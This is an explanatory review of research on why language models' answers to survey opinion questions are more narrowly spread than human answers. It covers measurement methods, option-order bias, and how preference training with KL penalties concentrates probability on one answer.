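# The narrow spread of language model opinions compared with human populations

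## How answers to a survey question become a distribution

An opinion distribution is the share of answers that falls on each option of a survey question. A population has one because its members disagree. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, so when the text is a survey question, it produces a distribution over the answer options. Market researchers and social scientists now put survey questions to models in place of people. They usually add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person or as a member of a described group, and count each reply as one person's answer. Such a reply is usually called a simulated respondent, and a set of them a silicon sample. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes commercial products advertised as providing answers within minutes at a fraction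 of the cost of fieldwork.

The spread of a distribution is how widely it divides among the answer options. Studies by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and by others found that AI estimates "understate the level of disagreement in public opinion", so their spread is too narrow. The size of the shortfall depends on how researchers obtain a distribution from a model and which measure they apply to it, so both need exact definitions.

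### From respondents to shares

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 what impact artificial intelligence would have on society over the next 20 years. The percentages who gave each answer form an opinion distribution: 4 percent answered "very positive", 12 percent "somewhat positive", 31 percent "equally positive and negative", 20 percent "somewhat negative" and 20 percent "very negative", while 13 percent were not sure.

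Each respondent contributes one answer to it. Write $F(h,q)$ for the answer of person $h$ to question $q$, as a list with a 1 at the chosen option and a 0 everywhere else. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 Pew questions into a test set for language models, OpinionQA, and defined the human distribution as a weighted sum:

$$D_H(q) = \sum_h w_h\,F(h,q), \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1$$

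With equal weights, this is a plain count. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) explains why Pew's weights are unequal. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of postal addresses, gives each member a base weight for the probability of recruitment, and then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known facts about the population. The February survey included extra Asian American adults to measure their opinions more precisely, and the weights reduced their answers to the group's actual share of the population.

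Surveying a sample also introduces sampling error. Pew's survey of 5,119 people has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the margin on a share near one half is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or 1.4 points here; the unequal weights account for the rest. The same formula gives 4.4 points for a subgroup of 500 people, which matters when a study compares a model with a small group such as one religious minority. The margin doesn't include errors from question wording, or differences between people who joined the panel and people who did not that remain after weighting. The cumulative response rate, counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts, is 3 percent. The human benchmark is therefore an estimate too, though its sampling error is small compared with the gaps between people and models.

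The distribution also depends on how people who give no opinion are counted. Dropping the 13 percent who were not sure and rescaling the rest raises the share answering "equally positive and negative" from 31 to 36 percent. Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals from both the human and the model distributions because a refusal has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They compare refusal rates separately.

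### From scores to shares

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and its lettered options, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, including the letters A, B, C and D. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which divides every score before the exponential is applied. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even and a low one concentrates them on the top token, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains. Typical settings run from 0 to 2. Because the software can't divide by zero, a setting of 0 in practice means always taking the token with the highest probability, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). At any other setting, the software draws one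 token at random according to the probabilities, so a lower-scoring token can still come up, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes.

Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 6.0, 2.1, 1.4 and −1.0, and ignore all other tokens. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 97, 2, 1 and 0 percent after rounding, because the exponential turns A's 3.9-point lead over B into odds of about 49 to 1. At temperature 2 the same scores give 79, 11, 8 and 2 percent, and at temperature 0.5 option A takes more than 99.9 percent. Raising the temperature flattens the shares without changing their ranking, but does not necessarily make them resemble any real population. Suchecki and Florès could not choose a temperature for GPT-5-mini because OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models do not support the setting.

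The spread of answers in a human survey comes from differences among people. A model asked the same question 5,119 times with no persona starts from the same scores each time, so any spread in its answers comes from random draws.

Researchers measure a model's distribution of answers in three ways. In one, Santurkar and colleagues took the next-token probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to sum to one, which discards any probability the model gave to other tokens.

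A second approach is to ask the model the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. Each answer is one draw, so an estimate from a hundred answers has sampling error, just as a survey of a hundred people does.

The third method is to ask for a verbalized distribution, in which the model writes the percentage of a group that would choose each option. These percentages need not match the model's probabilities of choosing each option when it is asked for a single answer.

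Which reading makes sense depends partly on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. All later training, called post-training, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses. Post-training consists of fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces the habit of reading option probabilities partly to base models, which follow instructions so poorly that their free completions are hard to interpret. An instruction-tuned model may open with a phrase such as "My answer is", so its first token may not be an option letter. *Look at the Text* shows a case in which a Llama 2 chat model's first-token probabilities favoured one option and its written answer gave another, and *My Answer is C* (2024) reports the same kind of mismatch with the OpinionQA questions.

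Rescaling can also hide how little probability a model put on the answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that their models put at least 30 percent of the probability on these letters in total, on average, and that post-trained models put notably more. For some base models, then, a large part of the probability could lie outside the distribution that the study compared with people.

Different ways of reading a model's distribution can give different results, even for a coin flip. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails strayed far from the stated bias, whereas written percentages and a written sequence of 30 flips stayed much closer to it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as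 survey respondents, also notes that the format of the request changes what a model appears to believe. A claim that a model's opinions are narrow is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the distribution.

### Measuring spread and distance

Two measures of spread recur in this literature. Normalized entropy is the entropy of the distribution divided by its maximum for $N$ options:

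$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when all the answers fall on one option and 1 when they split evenly across the options. To compute variance, researchers code the options 1 to $N$ and calculate $\sum_i p_i (i-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean answer. Variance depends on the order of the options but entropy doesn't, so the two can rank distributions differently. On a four-point scale, a public that splits 50/50 between the two extremes has the largest possible variance, 2.25, but a normalized entropy of 0.5. An even four-way split has a variance of 1.25 and a normalized entropy of 1.

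Human answers are also more spread out on some questions than on others. When Pew asked whether more use of AI would make personal information more or less secure, 71 percent said less secure, and the normalized entropy over all four options, including "not sure", is 0.63. On a question about AI's impact on society, the normalized entropy is 0.91 among those who took a position. A low entropy for a model therefore means little without the human figure for the same question.

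Spread alone cannot show whether a model favours the right answers. For that one needs a distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. Meister and colleagues average it over questions and groups to measure distributional alignment, which is how closely a model's opinion distribution matches that of a named human group.

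Santurkar and colleagues object to total variation for ordered options. If every person answered "a great deal", a model with all its probability on "a fair amount" and one with all its probability on "not at all" would both be at distance 1, although the first is plainly nearer. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving the whole distribution by one step costs 1. For options coded 1 to $N$ it is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares:

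$$WD(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

with $P_k$ and $Q_k$ the shares that fall on options 1 to $k$. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score $1 - WD/(N-1)$ runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. The two models in their example would score 0.67 and 0 on a four-point scale. A final option such as "neither" goes to the middle of the scale.

In this example, people's answers to a question split 40/30/20/10 and a model's split 97/2/1/0, as with the scores above. A third column shows an even guess, with 25% on each option.

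| | People | Model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (percent) | 40/30/20/10 | 97/2/1/0 | 25/25/25/25 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.92 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Total variation distance from people | 0 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Alignment score | 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The cumulative shares are 40, 70 and 90 percent for people and 97, 99 and 100 percent for the model. The gaps of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10 add up to 0.96, so the alignment score is $1 - 0.96/3 = 0.68$.

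The model has the right top answer but scores worse than a guess that uses no information about the population. The same pattern appears outside this invented example. In the data of Meister and colleagues, an even guess has an average total variation distance of 0.363 from the human groups, while a guess that puts everything on each group's true top answer has a distance of 0.712. Both distances favor flat distributions, so high scores warrant some suspicion. In tests by Santurkar and colleagues, the smallest base model, ada, with 350 million parameters, scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter davinci against every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal. Ada may have captured public opinion better, but a flatter distribution would produce the same result.

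Small samples, by contrast, make a source look worse than it is. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average, so a distance of zero is not a fair standard for 30 simulated answers.

### Variance between and within personas

All of these measures treat the answers as one pile. A persona prompt gives the answers a structure, because a silicon sample can vary from one described profile to the next as well as among repeated answers for the same profile. Let $Y$ be the answer, coded as a number, and $P$ the profile. The law of total variance states that

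$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}(Y \mid P)\big) + \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)\big)$$

Total variance equals between-persona variance plus within-persona variance. The between-persona part measures how much the average answer varies from one profile to another, and the within-persona part measures how much answers vary among people who share a profile.

The 40/30/20/10 population could consist of two equally large groups, one answering 60/30/10/0 and the other 20/30/30/20. Their mean answers are 1.5 and 2.5, so the between-persona variance is 0.25. The variances inside the groups are 0.45 and 1.05, which average 0.75 and bring the total to 1.0. A model that always answers 1 for the first group's profile and 3 for the second's would have the same mean of 2.0, the same total variance of 1.0, and an alignment score of 0.87. But all of that variance is between personas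 and none is within them, so the model exaggerates the difference between the groups and removes all disagreement inside them.

Real profiles are harder because a detailed description may fit only one person in the sample. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), which works with the General Social Survey of US adults, uses broad groups and compares the standard deviation of the group averages with the standard deviations inside each group. Standard deviations, unlike variances, do not add up to the total. Suchecki and Florès instead built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from 31 attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and used regression to measure how well the attributes predict answers to 15 attitude questions. With total human variance set to 1, the attributes account for 0.192 of the variance in the human answers and leave 0.808 within profiles. On the same scale, GPT-5-mini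 has 0.468 between profiles and 0.147 within them, a total of 0.615. The model therefore has more than twice the human variance between profiles and less than a fifth of the human variance within them, which its moderately narrow total does not show.

Not all of the human 0.808 reflects settled opinion, because within-persona variance also includes hasty or careless answers and any real pattern that the regression fails to capture. To test the effect of hasty or careless answers, Suchecki and Florès assumed lower and lower reliability for the human answers, down to 0.5 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. The persona still predicted the model's answers better than the human ones.

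## How narrow model answers are compared with human ones

GPT-5-mini's answers have moderately less variance than human answers, which is one of the milder results in this literature. Other measurements range from almost no variation to answers that divide more evenly than those of any human population in the comparison. The results differ mostly because researchers used different types of model and different prompts, and only some corrected for the order of the answer options.

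### Near-unanimous answers from early models

Santurkar and colleagues put their 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had further training on human feedback. One of those five, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022, typically gave more than 0.99 of its probability to a single option. On a question with four options, that means a normalized entropy below 0.05. Even the lopsided human answers to Pew's question about personal information had a normalized entropy of 0.63.

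The same study compared each of nine models and 60 demographic groups, based on traits such as party, age, religion and income, with the US public as a whole. Every group was closer to the public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

A model's answers can match a human group's poorly because their distribution is too narrow or because it favours the wrong answer. To distinguish these cases, Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with a sharpened version of each political group's distribution, concentrated on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates. Its answers reflected the popular views in those groups but left out the disagreement within them. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99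 percent.

Tuning lowered some models' scores more than others. The alignment score with political moderates fell from 0.792 for the base model davinci to 0.705 for text-davinci-003, but only from 0.810 for AI21's j1-grande to 0.804 for its tuned version.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the comparison international. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and a written list of principles. When they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to "a strong economy". In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent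 of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose that answer.

A model can also give almost no probability to a common human opinion without settling on a single answer. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the Anthropic model gave 67.3 percent to "depends on the situation" and most of the rest to the two other permissive options. It gave only 0.8 percent to "morally unacceptable", which about 31 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Russians chose. Durmus and colleagues report high confidence in a single answer only for some questions, so their examples show how large the gap between model and human answers can be, but not how common it is.

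Both of these studies read probabilities from the model, whereas Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, collected written answers. They took 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology studies with new participants, and ran each about 1,000 times on text-davinci-003 at temperature 1. In six of the 14, a central question drew the same answer in all or nearly all runs, which made the planned analysis impossible. The six included a trolley dilemma, a choice between $50 and a kiss from a film star, and a question about political orientation. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers questions of preference as if they had one right answer. In a follow-up on one such question, the answer stayed the same when they changed the demographic details placed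 before the question.

The model's answers varied enough to analyse in the other eight experiments, but at least one of these shows signs of the same narrowness. Participants in that experiment rate how generous a gift is. The effect size is the difference between the average ratings of two gifts, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It was 0.78 for the people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for the model. A rating scale limits how far apart two averages can be, so the model's effect size almost certainly reflects a tiny standard deviation.

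Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found that models show low variance and a strong bias on each topic, and that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next. They call this pattern "machine bias" to distinguish it from the social bias that critics usually suspect, in which a model speaks for particular groups. If a model always answered like a liberal graduate, researchers who knew this could give its answers less weight or balance them with others, but they can't correct the answers this way when the bias has no stable direction.

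Santurkar and colleagues had found a weaker form of this inconsistency. For each model, they calculated the share of topics on which the demographic group closest to the model was also the closest overall. The shares ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, whose answers were generally liberal, was closer to conservatives on religion.

### Entropy in later models

Developers have long since replaced text-davinci-003. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three newer, openly available instruction-tuned models with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. The human answers had an average normalized entropy of 0.766, ranging from 0.663 in the least divided country to 0.885 in the most divided. When the prompt named no country or group, the normalized entropy of the models' option probabilities was 0.168 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.415 for OLMo-3.1-32B and 0.514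 for Llama-3.1-70B, all below the figure for the least divided country.

The three models also differ greatly from each other. Qwen's average entropy is near 0.16, which is about the entropy of a 94/6 split between two of four options. Llama's average is near 0.5, the entropy of a 50/50 split between two of four options.

Liu and colleagues then asked six models to answer as a member of a named group, using OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a survey about which books people would read. They report the gap between each model's entropy and the human figure of 0.751. Subtracting each gap from 0.751 gives the model's entropy, shown in the last column below.

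| | World Values Survey, no group named | Three datasets, group named |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.09 |

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, concentrates its option probabilities nearly as much as text-davinci-003, so the narrowness persisted in a later model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only 2026 model in the table, has the widest spread of the six. It was measured at a temperature of 1 because at 0 the service returned all the probability on one option. The method requires next-token probabilities, which limited Liu and colleagues' choice of commercial models, and the six do not include the strongest systems of 2026.

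### How option order shapes the answers

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a model's choice of letter reflects the content of the option beside it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this assumption on 43 models, ranging from small base models such as GPT-2 up to GPT-4. They gave the models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers facts such as sex, health insurance and income. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

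The first tests used base models and kept the answer options in their original order. The entropy of the answers depended mainly on model size and very little on the question. For example, people split almost evenly on the question about their sex, and nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given base model's answers had similar entropy on both questions.

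The letters themselves turned out to matter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers while leaving the letters in place, so that each answer appeared beside each letter equally often. A model that responds only to content would then choose A with an average probability of $1/k$ on a question with $k$ options. They define A-bias as the departure from that value:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{chooses A, averaged over orders}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

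All the models had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. The bias may arise because "A" often begins English sentences. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favouring I. Using labels with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters but increased the preference for particular positions in the list.

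To correct for both preferences, they averaged each answer's probability over all the orders:

$$\bar R(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\pi} R_\pi(a)$$

Here $R_\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ when the options appear in order $\pi$, and $M$ is the number of orders. Suppose a model gives 95 percent to whichever of two answers comes first. In either order its normalized entropy is 0.29, but the average over the two orders is 50/50, with an entropy of 1. A model that gives 95 percent to "agree" in both orders keeps its entropy of 0.29. In general, the entropy of the averaged distribution is never lower than the average of the separate entropies:

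$$H(\bar R) \ge \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\pi} H(R_\pi)$$

The two sides are equal only if the order makes no difference, so the gap between them measures how much the answers depend on the order.

After this correction, base models of all sizes had an entropy close to 1 on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their entropy generally stayed above that of the census answers. GPT-4's answers came closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

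That low count is partly due to the measure of distance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ is the one it is compared with. This divergence grows quickly when a model gives noticeable probability to an answer that few people choose. Suppose people split 5/95 on a question and a model splits 25/75. The model's divergence is 0.23 from the people's answers and 0.13 from an even split, so the even split appears closer. Total variation distance gives the opposite ranking, with 0.20 from the people's answers and 0.25 from the even split.

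The wider finding does not depend on this choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the work on Pew's opinion questions and the World Values Survey, using openly available models and the similarity measures from Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues. The models' answers were again closer to an even split than to the answers of any demographic group or country.

### Why some studies find peaks and others find even splits

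Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that model answers had higher entropy than those of any human population they examined, while Liu and colleagues report that model answers had lower entropy than those from any of 66 countries.

The results differ partly because the models are of different kinds. Base models gave the almost perfectly even answers, while text-davinci-003, the Anthropic model and all six models in *Speak vs. Know* had gone through post-training.

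The questions differ too. When the prompt describes no one, a census question such as "What is this person's sex?" refers to nobody in particular, so an even split is a sensible guess. A question about moral or political views invites an opinion, and post-training can push a model toward a particular one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same pattern in openly available models when they addressed the question to "you" or asked for an answer from someone in a US household, so the wording alone does not explain the result.

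Correcting for the order of the options matters most for instruction-tuned models, as one result from Park and colleagues shows. When they asked text-davinci-003 for its political orientation, its answer was conservative in 99.6 percent of runs. With the options reversed, it was liberal in 99.3 percent. Either order alone gives almost no variation, but pooling the two gives a nearly even split between conservative and liberal answers. Most of the model's other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed, so some of its uniform answers came from the content of the options and at least one came from their position.

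Survey researchers also shuffle options for human respondents, but people disagree even when they see the options in the same order. In a silicon sample with shuffled options, some or all of the spread may come from the shuffling. A researcher who saw only the pooled totals from text-davinci-003 could mistake that spread for political division in a population.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their findings held, so the findings don't depend on one particular order. But A-bias, the tendency to choose whichever option is labeled A, could still be a source of narrow answers, because a model that always prefers A has a narrow distribution in every order.

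The same uncertainty affects the newer entropies. Liu and colleagues don't mention averaging over option orders, so some of the concentration they measured could come from letters and positions. Another of their results suggests that content also matters. They scored each model's top answer by its closeness to the most common human answer, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. With the country named in the prompt, the three open models scored between 0.75 and 0.81. A random choice on a four-point scale would average between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on where the most common human answer lies. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model that always picks A also scores well on questions where A is the popular answer. Averaging these models' option probabilities over all orders would show how much of the narrowness remains.

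### Why divided groups appear to match models best

A model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will match any group whose answers are spread the same way, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in every survey they used, the more evenly divided a group was, the better aligned the models appeared to be with it.

This offers another explanation for some of the early findings. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. In the same Pew surveys, these groups' answers are the closest to even among the income, ideological and religious groups. All the models poorly matched people aged 65 and over and widowed people, whose answers are the furthest from even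 among the age and marital groups. Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions to the pattern before the correction for order. These three had used the most computing power in pre-training of the models in that comparison.

A flat distribution can produce the same effect in a recent instruction-tuned model. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B to write out percentages for World Values Survey questions without naming a country, then ranked the 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the model's percentages. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are close to even on average, and the model's percentages were also very flat, with an entropy of 0.871. The alignment scores for three countries show how well an even split scores without any knowledge.

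| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Improvement over even split | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

The model's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost identical, but its improvement over an even split is nearly four times larger for the United States. An even split scores higher for Mongolia, which leaves less room for improvement. Measured as a share of the gap between the even split's score and a perfect score, the improvement is 18 percent for Mongolia, 46 percent for the United States and 7 percent for Myanmar. Mongolia's second place is therefore weak evidence of how well the model represents Mongolians.

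OLMo was the extreme case. Mongolia's rank under the other five models ranged from 8th to 26th. Liu and colleagues do not rule out a real similarity between OLMo's opinions and Mongolian ones. Their check of alignment scores against a test of cultural knowledge covers 11 countries and regions, but not Mongolia.

### Whether multiple-choice answers predict free text

Santurkar and colleagues left open whether opinions measured through multiple choice would also appear in ordinary conversation, which is how most people use language models. *My Answer is C* gives a reason to doubt that they would, because it found a mismatch between the probabilities models assign to the options and the answers they write.

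The multiple-choice format can also turn a refusal to take sides into an opinion. When Durmus and colleagues let their model continue its answer to the question about unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and then wrote that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments. Counting only the letter records this answer as an opinion, though someone reading the full reply would probably not. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models chose the refusal option as little as 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though developers encourage such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. A model with a narrow distribution over letters may therefore describe several views in free text without choosing any of them.

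A model's free-text answers can also vary when its multiple-choice answers do not. Park and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to name a long-term goal, and its answers in different runs included learning Spanish, becoming a freelance software developer and achieving financial freedom. This does not prove that the model's free-text political opinions would vary as well, because a question about personal goals has far more possible answers than one about political orientation. But near-zero variation on a multiple-choice question is evidence only about that question in that format, so researchers need to test free text separately.

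### Where the strong claim holds

The best support for the claim that model answers are more peaked than those of any human population comes from Liu and colleagues' World Values Survey figures. All three models had a narrower spread of answers than all 66 countries and regions, and the gap between the widest model and the least divided country was 0.15. These figures are averages over many questions, so a country could still be more united than a model on a single question. In Durmus and colleagues' figures on unmarried adults, a model spread its probability over several options while missing a common view. National populations are also large and mixed. A small group of like-minded people could be more unanimous than any country, so a comparison with 66 countries cannot show that models are narrower than every possible human population.

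The claim that models' answers are narrower than human ones fails for base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models' answers were almost evenly spread across the options after the correction for order. The claim also fails for the same three instruction-tuned models when they write out percentages. Their written distributions had entropies of 0.83 to 0.87 on the World Values Survey, flatter than the human average and within the range of the 66 countries, although these percentages often disagree with the answers the models give. The evidence is mixed for answers collected one at a time. Text-davinci-003 gave almost no variation in six experiments and enough to analyse in eight, and GPT-5-mini's answers with detailed personas were only moderately narrow.

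When instruction-tuned models answer multiple-choice opinion questions without a persona, and researchers measure the option probabilities with the options in only one order, the answers of the models tested so far are usually much more concentrated than those of national populations. For the newer models, researchers have not measured how much of that concentration comes from the content of the answers and how much from the order of the options.

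## Why training after the base model narrows the answers

Base models gave nearly even answers, and the most lopsided answers came from post-trained models, so post-training is the likely cause of the narrowing. Some stages of post-training change what the training rewards, and others mainly change the text the model learns from.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining, the training that produces a base model, lowers the cross-entropy loss for each context:

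$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of continuation $y$ in the text and $q(y)$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss equals the entropy of $p$ plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$, so it is lowest when $q = p$. If 55 percent of the writers who take a side on some question approve and 45 percent disapprove, the best possible model answers 55/45. Leaving out the minority would be very costly, because $-\ln q(y)$ grows without limit as $q(y)$ approaches zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, call this objective mass-covering.

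A base model learns how common each opinion is in text, so someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never posts. Pretraining has no equivalent of Pew's survey weights to correct for this. Even a perfect base model would reproduce the spread of written opinion, which may differ from the spread in a population.

### The optimum of preference training

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

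$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The second sum is a KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With no penalty, the best strategy would give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, one sets the derivative for each $p(y)$ to zero while keeping the total at one. This makes $r(y) - \beta\ln\big(p(y)/p_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$ the same for every answer, so

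$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum. In practice the starting point is often a model that has already had some fine-tuning.

For two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

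$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(A)}{p_{\text{base}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a base model splits 55/45 between two answers, the reward difference is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reward favours the majority answer, its odds rise from 1.2 to 181 and its share to 99.5 percent. A favoured minority answer would get 99.2 percent, so the base model's split hardly affects the result. The table gives the favoured answer's share at three penalty weights, with the same reward difference.

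| $\beta$ | Reward favours the 55 percent answer | Reward favours the 45 percent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% |

A reward difference of 0.5 is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards, the share of raters who prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, which is 62 percent here. Training turns this 62/38 split among raters into a 99.5/0.5 split in the model. Even if raters' opinions split 55/45, as the base model's answers do, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would push the model to 90/10, assuming raters choose the answer they agree with.

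Some developers use much weaker penalties. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) cite 0.001 as a common value for $\beta$. With that value, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum.

### What the penalty does and does not cause

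Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that training with the KL penalty minimises a "mode-seeking" divergence, which leads a model to settle on one high-reward answer and ignore other valid ones. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. They agree that the training moves the model toward its target, $p^*$, by minimising that divergence, but note that mode-seeking behaviour appears when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model can give any probabilities to a handful of options, so it can match a target with two peaks. If it ends with one peak, this is more likely because $p^*$ has only one. Reversing the direction of the penalty changes the family of targets, but with a small $\beta$ those targets can be just as narrow.

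*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof starts from the same optimum and correctly shows that every answer keeps a probability above zero if the starting model gave it one. But that probability can be too small to preserve the spread of opinion in a survey. With 99.5 percent on one answer, a silicon sample of 5,119 would contain about 28 dissenters, compared with about 2,300 under a 55/45 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful explanation, that maximising expected reward pushes the model toward one answer and the penalty only opposes this, so its strength needs careful tuning.

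If $r(A) = r(B)$, the exponential is 1 and the 55/45 split survives at any value of $\beta$, so the penalty alone doesn't narrow anything. But the rewards have to be very close for the split to stay near 55/45. At $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.04 in favour of the majority answer turns 55/45 into 65/35, and a difference of 0.02 the other way produces an even split. GX-Chen and colleagues list equal rewards among the settings that lead to narrow targets, but they have in mind starting models that already heavily favour one correct answer, an imbalance that equal rewards also preserve.

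Reward models do not seem to treat opinions equally. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open-source reward models to score the answer options of 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into shares with a softmax. The alignment scores depended strongly on the reward model, whereas equal rewards for all options would have given all seven models even splits and identical alignment scores. On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, and Elle found similar trends on OpinionQA.

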